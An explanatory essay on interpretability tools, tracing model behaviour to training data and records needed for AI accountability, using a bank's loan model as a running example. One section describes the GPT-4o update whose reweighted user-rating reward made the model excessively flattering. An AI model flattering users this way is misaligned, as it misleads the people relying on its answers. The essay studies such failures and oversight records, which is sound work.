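Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) says that a full account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving workable. The team now favours safety work that can produce benefits within 18 months. Its text-producing tools already form the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but it does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A monitor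 can be useful without a proven causal explanation, since it only has to flag cases for a person to examine.

### From behaviour to training

Even a perfect account of the activations would show how the model produced its answer, but not why training produced a model that works that way.

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a message written in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the autoencoder's text referred to Russian even before the message mentioned vodka. When they changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. It seemed to keep treating the user as a non-native English speaker. They suspected that in some training examples the prompts had been translated into English but the answers had not, and they found such examples when they searched the training data.

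The tool may not have been needed to identify the faulty data as a possible cause. In the guessing test from *Would this change your answer?*, Claude Opus 4.1 named the faulty data first in nine of ten attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in three of ten. The training data turned a plausible guess into a well-supported explanation. Training a model without the faulty examples would have tested that explanation directly.

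### The GPT-4o update

Sometimes the cause of a behaviour is a combination of training changes rather than any particular example. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the GPT-4o update that made the model excessively flattering. The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

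Suppose a model is trained on a weighted average of a main signal and user ratings. In this invented example, the main signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the candid answer scores higher, at 0.74 to 0.66. If it counts for only 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.68. Training would then push the model towards flattery, although nobody had asked for it and neither signal had changed. An investigator could find the changed weighting in the training settings, but not in any conversation with the model.

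OpenAI's tests before the release had mostly looked good, and so had a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release did not include one specifically for sycophancy. The company began restoring the previous version on 28 April, three days after the update.

Because OpenAI had kept the old version, it could run the same prompts through both versions. That would show whether the update had made the model more flattering, but not which change was responsible. To find out, the company would have to train more versions that left out some of the changes. Four changes can be combined in 16 ways, and testing each one separately might miss a problem that appears only when two are combined. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no such experiment.

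### What differs between two versions

Comparing the internal states of two versions of a model can narrow the search for what changed its behaviour. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes how OpenAI previously compared a model before and after a harmful round of training. The researchers listed the sparse-autoencoder features whose activity had changed most, then steered with each to see whether it affected the behaviour. However, training changes many things at once, and the features that change most may not be the ones that cause the behaviour.

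Dupre la Tour and Mossing instead compared good and bad answers from a single model to the same prompts. For each feature, they estimated how much it contributed to an answer:

$$\delta_i \approx -(g \cdot d_i)\,\bigl((a - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\bigr)$$

Here $a$ is the activations, $\bar{a}$ is their usual average, and $d_i$ is the feature's direction. The gradient $g$ measures how a small change in the activations would affect the model's loss on that answer, which is lower when the answer is more probable. A feature scores zero if it was no more active than usual, however large its potential effect, or if it was active but had no effect. The formula therefore estimates which features actually contributed. It is only an approximation, and the researchers still checked the results by steering.

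Researchers tested the new ranking on a model that had learned to give false health advice and then misbehaved more widely, and on another that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it should not have. The ranking found more features that could steer the behaviour than comparing model versions did. The same feature, associated with outrage and extreme language, ranked first in both cases, and boosting it in a well-behaved model increased both kinds of fault. This is a useful clue to what the faults have in common, but it does not identify the training examples that caused them.

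### Tracing a behaviour to training examples

The most direct way to measure the influence of a training example is to retrain the model without it. The bank could do this with its small loan model in minutes. If it suspected that one harsh loan officer's past decisions had influenced the model, it could remove them, retrain, and see whether the new model still refused the applicant from 3 March. It should repeat the training with several random seeds, since models can differ by chance.

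Retraining a large language model for each suspicion would cost far too much, so researchers estimate the result. Pruthi and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, use copies of the model saved during training. If $z$ is a training example and $z'$ is the output to explain, the score is

$$I(z, z') = \sum_t \eta_t\, \nabla \ell(z) \cdot \nabla \ell(z')$$

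The sum runs over the saved copies, $\eta_t$ is the size of the training step, and $\nabla \ell$ is the gradient of the loss, the direction of weight change that would raise the loss fastest. Suppose a model has two weights, the gradients are $(0.4, -0.2)$ for a past loan and $(0.5, 0.1)$ for the refusal, and the step size is 0.1. The score is $0.1 \times (0.20 - 0.02) = 0.018$. Training on the past loan would have lowered the loss on the refusal by about 0.018, so it made the refusal slightly more likely.

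These estimates can rank millions of examples, more than anyone could read. But the formula adds up small steps and ignores how a different early step would have changed the rest of training. The estimates can also mislead people about duplicates. If 1,000 similar cases together taught the model to refuse people with a missed payment, removing any one of them would change almost nothing. Since the estimates cover only the examples, they would not show that OpenAI had changed the balance between two rewards.

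OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI (Liu et al., 2025), finds long or unusual stretches of a model's answer that appear word for word in its training data, and shows the documents that contain them within seconds. It works for the institute's OLMo models because their training data are public, unlike those of most commercial models.

A match can show that a model's strange claim appears on a particular web page, or that an apparently original sentence is a copy. It does not prove that the page produced the answer, and the tool's creators warn against reading it that way. The model may have learned the same fact from many paraphrases that the search cannot find. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse et al., 2023) found that as models grow, the most influential training passages tend to share an answer's ideas more than its wording. For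 GPT-4o, such a search might have found many flattering sentences, but it would have missed the thumbs-up ratings that rewarded the model for writing them, because the ratings contain no text to match.

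## How much should be recorded, and is an explanation needed for accountability?

Finding out why a model refused someone a loan may require the weights it used at the time, many reruns and a search of its training data. Some researchers argue that holding the bank to account doesn't require this, because the people who chose, tested and used the model can answer for what they did. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) lists identifiable actors, ways to question them, possible consequences, and records that let others trace their actions and justifications as requirements for accountability, but does not list a causal account of the model.

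### Judging the people who chose the model

In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, the computer scientist Joshua Kroll (2018) argues that no system is wholly inscrutable, because whoever deploys a system has decided that it is good enough for some purpose, and others can examine the reasons for that decision. Kroll therefore recommends that companies record their assumptions, their choices and their reasons for thinking a system adequate, rather than explain each output.

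Kroll describes a credit model that learns that well-dressed borrowers tend to repay. Good clothes may correlate with high income, but they don't make anyone creditworthy, and applicants could dress up to get a loan. A competent review would reject the model. Kroll calls the use of inadequate technology malpractice and compares it with medicine, where doctors must meet a standard of care even though nobody can foresee every outcome.

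The review is easy if clothing is one of the listed inputs. If the model received a photograph of each applicant, the reviewers would first have to find out whether the clothes affected the model's output, which is a causal question.

*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) takes its approach from English administrative law, under which courts review the decisions of public bodies. Rather than judge whether a decision was correct, the courts generally ask whether the official considered everything relevant, ignored everything irrelevant, got the facts right and avoided even the appearance of bias. Officials have no general duty to give reasons. Cobbe and colleagues recommend the same attention to the whole process, though they don't want to impose these legal standards on private companies.

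For the bank, that would mean keeping records from well before the first application. These would cover why the bank wanted a model, what it asked of the supplier, where the past cases came from, which tests it ran and who approved the result. Once the model was in use, the bank would record its inputs and outputs, what staff saw on their screens and what they did next. Cobbe and colleagues insist on recording what actually happens, because daily practice often differs from the manual.

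Records like these can show negligence. Suppose a test report shows that the document agent misread 4% of payslips, and the minutes show that the committee approved it anyway without adding a check. A court might well find the bank negligent, even if nobody knows why the network misread those payslips.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held an airline responsible for a chatbot that had wrongly told a customer he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. It was enough that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and that the customer had relied on it. The tribunal did not need to know how the chatbot produced the answer.

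Some laws don't require proof of carelessness. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of strict product liability in the United States, where a person injured by a badly designed product can win damages without showing how the manufacturer reached the design decision.

### Where the cause still matters

Proof that the bank was careless does not show that the carelessness caused a particular applicant to be refused the loan. An applicant whose income was misread may also have missed a payment that was enough on its own for a refusal.

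Statistics can't settle this for an individual, as Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out. Suppose a software fault affected a random half of the bank's 2,000 applicants. The model refused 400 of the 1,000 people affected and 320 of the other 1,000, so the fault probably caused about 80 refusals. If it never helped anyone, the chance that it caused the refusal of any one of the 400 is

$$\frac{0.40 - 0.32}{0.40} = 20\%$$

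All 400 could lose their cases in a court where each must prove that the fault more likely than not made the difference, even though it had caused the bank to refuse about 80 of them a loan. If the bank had kept the applications and the model, it could rerun all 400 without the fault and identify the 80.

The right repair also depends on the cause of the failure. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer service agent that normally looks up a person's order history before giving advice. When the lookup service limits the number of requests, the agent gives generic advice instead. Someone who read only the answers might retrain the model, but the problem would return the next time the service was busy. Cobbe and colleagues warn that incomplete process records may also suggest that a problem lies in the wrong place.

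Doshi-Velez and colleagues say an explanation for someone contesting a decision should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a particular factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases came out differently. The last question matters when a bank is allowed to consider income but seems to give it more weight for some applicants than for others.

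Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, argue that people who want fairness and a chance to contest decisions are better served by understanding why a decision is correct than by transparency. The bank could perhaps satisfy the applicant from 3 March this way, by showing that its lending policy rules out anyone with those debts and a missed payment. But if the model refuses such people in one district and approves them elsewhere, each refusal would be correct under the policy and the pattern could still be discriminatory. To detect that, someone has to compare cases or change the postcode and run the model again.

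Doshi-Velez and colleagues don't want every decision explained, because explanations take time and money. They find that society usually demands one when a decision affects somebody else, when knowing about an error would be useful, and when there is reason to suspect one. As a compromise, a bank could store what it would need to explain any refusal, but produce the explanation only when someone has grounds to ask. The bank has to plan for this in advance, because without stored records it may be unable to reconstruct what its model did, whereas a doctor who wrote nothing down can still give reasons if a patient sues.

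### A double standard for machines?

Loan officers refused applicants long before banks had models, and nobody examined the officers' brains to explain the refusals. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent people are. A loan officer may sincerely attribute a refusal to the applicant's debts when it was caused by a first impression. The science writer Emma Young (2022) describes research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people demand less explanation from judges, recruiters and doctors because they wrongly believe they understand how humans decide.

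Zerilli and colleagues would accept from a machine the kind of explanation people give each other, in terms of beliefs and aims. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this way of explaining behaviour the intentional stance. An example would be "It refused because it took the debts to be too high for the income." Zerilli and colleagues prefer this kind of explanation to a description of the network's internal structure.

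The philosopher Scott Robbins opposes any general requirement that AI be explicable. He argues that an explanation is useful only to people who already know which considerations are acceptable, and that such people could write an ordinary program instead. The second claim seems doubtful, because a bank can know that it must not use ethnicity without knowing the best rule for predicting who will repay a loan.

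In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill splits the argument into two premises: that opaque AI is at least as transparent as people are, and that, if so, the demand for more transparency is mistaken. Hill rejects the second premise. It does look weak, since people and machines might both be too opaque for some decisions.

Explanations in terms of beliefs can also leave out what an engineer needs. In 2018 a Boeing 737 Max crashed, killing 189 people, after a faulty sensor misreported the aircraft's angle and the control software pushed the nose down. We can fairly say the software "believed" that the nose was too high, but to prevent another crash, engineers had to know that it relied on a single sensor.

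It is also practical to ask more of the model than of a loan officer, because the bank can rerun the model. When hidden bias is a concern, courts don't rely only on people's stated reasons. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that in American cases about jury selection, jobs and housing, statistics showing that decisions disproportionately exclude a group can be enough to require the decision-maker to explain them. They recommend that, for now, AI systems meet a standard of explanation similar to the one for people. That is a sensible minimum, but it will be too low for a model that makes the same mistake in thousands of cases.

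### Recording how people and the system shared the work

A person and a system often produce a decision together. Suppose the bank's log shows that the model returned "refuse" and an officer pressed "confirm". The officer may have studied the file for ten minutes or clicked after two seconds, and may not have had the authority to overrule the model.

A 2026 paper, *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, argues that logs of inputs, outputs, versions and tool calls are insufficient for high-risk work of this kind. Many serious failures, it says, come from breakdowns in delegation, oversight and the division of roles, and not from a single bad output. It proposes a minimum record with six parts:

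- **Authority transitions:** when control passed between the officer and the system.
- **Declared and observed role:** whether a model that the bank describes as an adviser was in practice making the decisions.
- **Oversight checkpoints:** where a person was supposed to check the work, and whether they did.
- **Repair episodes:** when someone noticed a misunderstanding and corrected it.
- **Grounding signals:** evidence that the person and the system were working from the same understanding of the case.
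- **Final decision ownership:** who was responsible for the outcome.

If officers had confirmed each of the last 1,000 refusals, the bank would need further evidence to justify still calling the model an adviser. The number alone would not prove that they had stopped reading the files, because the model might have been right every time. The paper illustrates its proposal with an invented hiring process and the Air Canada case, so we do not yet know whether such records would help a real investigation.

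*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a record can meet the literal terms of the AI Act's logging rule without showing that effective human oversight was possible. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) also treats logging and oversight as separate duties. It cites a security standard from OWASP, a software security organisation, under which audit logs should record who approved an action, when, with what settings and with what result.

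Existing logs may not even record who approved a result. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that set up logging partly to comply with the AI Act. The logging allowed its developers to trace what had happened inside the system, but the log identified only the customer's organisation, not the person who had overseen the result. Recording that person would mean changing the login and logging systems, and might conflict with data privacy.

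### The costs of fuller records

A detailed log of an agent's work contains a lot of personal data. To check an applicant's income, the bank's agents may read payslips, tax returns and emails that mention relatives who are not applicants. Under the GDPR, organisations may use only the personal data they need for a stated purpose, and may keep it only for as long as they need it. datenschutz-notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* describes the Act's six-month minimum as a legal baseline for retention schedules. To keep logs longer, the bank needs a better reason than the chance of a future complaint, since that would justify keeping everything indefinitely.

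Checks for discrimination make this harder. The bank can't easily test whether its model uses a proxy for ethnicity unless it knows the ethnicity of some applicants. Doshi-Velez and colleagues would let developers collect such data but use it only to test the system.

A large store of prompts is also attractive to thieves, and Cobbe and colleagues add that it may interest police and surveillance agencies. They recommend encryption, strict access controls and a log of who opened the records. They also warn of a "transparency paradox", in which reviewers receive so much material that they can't find what matters.

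People may also change their behaviour when someone records it. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 people who worked with algorithmic systems. Their organisations kept automatic records in 87% of cases, and half of the respondents reported that record-keeping had brought positive changes. But 23 said that employees had resisted or evaded it. One described colleagues who altered large amounts of data to meet their performance targets and changed it back after the audit. The respondents came from an online panel and most had no more than five years' experience, so the percentages are only a rough guide. Still, an officer who knows that the bank times each review could leave the file open for a while before pressing "confirm".

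Companies may also refuse access to protect trade secrets. Cobbe and colleagues describe an Australian who could not find out how an automated system had calculated a rental subsidy, because a third party owned the system and claimed intellectual property rights. Doshi-Velez and colleagues argue that an investigator can often test a system without seeing how it works, by changing an input such as race and comparing the results. This approach protects the secrets of a large model fairly well. But someone could work out a very simple model from a few exact scores, so its owner might reasonably ask for an independent expert to run the tests and report only the findings.

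*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that when several agents contribute to a decision, the logs needed to reconstruct it are spread among them. Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on its behalf. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that when work involves several controllers and processors, they have no shared way to pool the evidence. A zero-retention contract, under which the provider of a rented model stores no inputs or outputs, reduces the risk of a leak, but it also means that the full text the bank's agents sent to the model is lost unless the bank saved it.

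### Keeping less by default

One way to limit these costs is to delete detailed records after a short period unless a complaint, an accident or a suspicious result triggers a hold, which suspends deletion of the related records. For a refused loan, the hold should cover the log, the model version and the documents that the agents retrieved.

A hold placed on records after a complaint can come too late. Suppose the bank keeps detailed logs for six months and its model provider keeps them for 30 days. If an applicant complains after ten weeks, the bank can save its own logs, but the provider will already have deleted its copy. The bank therefore has to store everything it might need from the provider, or agree on a longer retention period in the contract. A hold also doesn't help with harm that nobody has noticed, such as a slow drift towards refusing older applicants. Keeping refusal rates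 for each age group and a small random sample of complete records would help the bank detect and investigate such harm.

Redacting a log protects privacy but can remove the information that influenced a decision. In the hiring experiment described earlier, the candidate's name influenced the decision. If the employer had blanked out the names in its log, an investigator could not have repeated the original run or found the effect. The employer could instead replace each name with a code and store the key separately, so that an investigator with permission could restore the names. Coded records are still personal data under the GDPR, so the employer would eventually have to delete them too.

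Some material is too sensitive to publish but safe enough to show to a few vetted people. Ezell and colleagues note that public databases of AI incidents rely on voluntary reports, which usually leave out details such as an agent's reasoning text. Investigators who work at an AI company's offices, as METR's did at OpenAI, can read that text under a confidentiality agreement. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that organisations secure the right to audit their suppliers, or to compel information from them, in the original contract.

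Companies also need a reason not to delete inconvenient evidence. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that courts can already draw conclusions against a party that could have provided the missing information, and that some courts have imposed liability for unreasonable record-keeping.

### Matching records to purposes

How much the bank should keep depends on what somebody will use the records for:

| Purpose | Main question | Useful records | Does anyone need to know why the model did it? |
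|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Is the system getting worse or treating groups differently? | Versions, scores, later outcomes, refusal rates by group, a sample of complete records | Not to notice a problem, but usually to fix it |
| Individual appeal | Was this decision right, and what would have changed it? | The person's data, the exact model and cut-off, what the officer saw and did | Yes, at least which inputs made the difference |
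| Incident investigation | What happened, and could it happen again? | Complete traces, model snapshot, retrieved documents, serving details, training records | Yes, sometimes as far back as the training |
| Liability claim | Who is responsible, and did their conduct or product cause the harm? | Test reports, approvals, contracts, warnings, oversight records, the data from the case | Sometimes, depending on the law and on whether anyone disputes the cause |

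Even under strict liability, a claimant must show that the product caused the injury. If a self-driving car hits a parked van, that link is obvious without any knowledge of the car's software. For a refused loan, it may be the hardest thing to prove, because the applicant has to show that a properly working system would have approved the loan.
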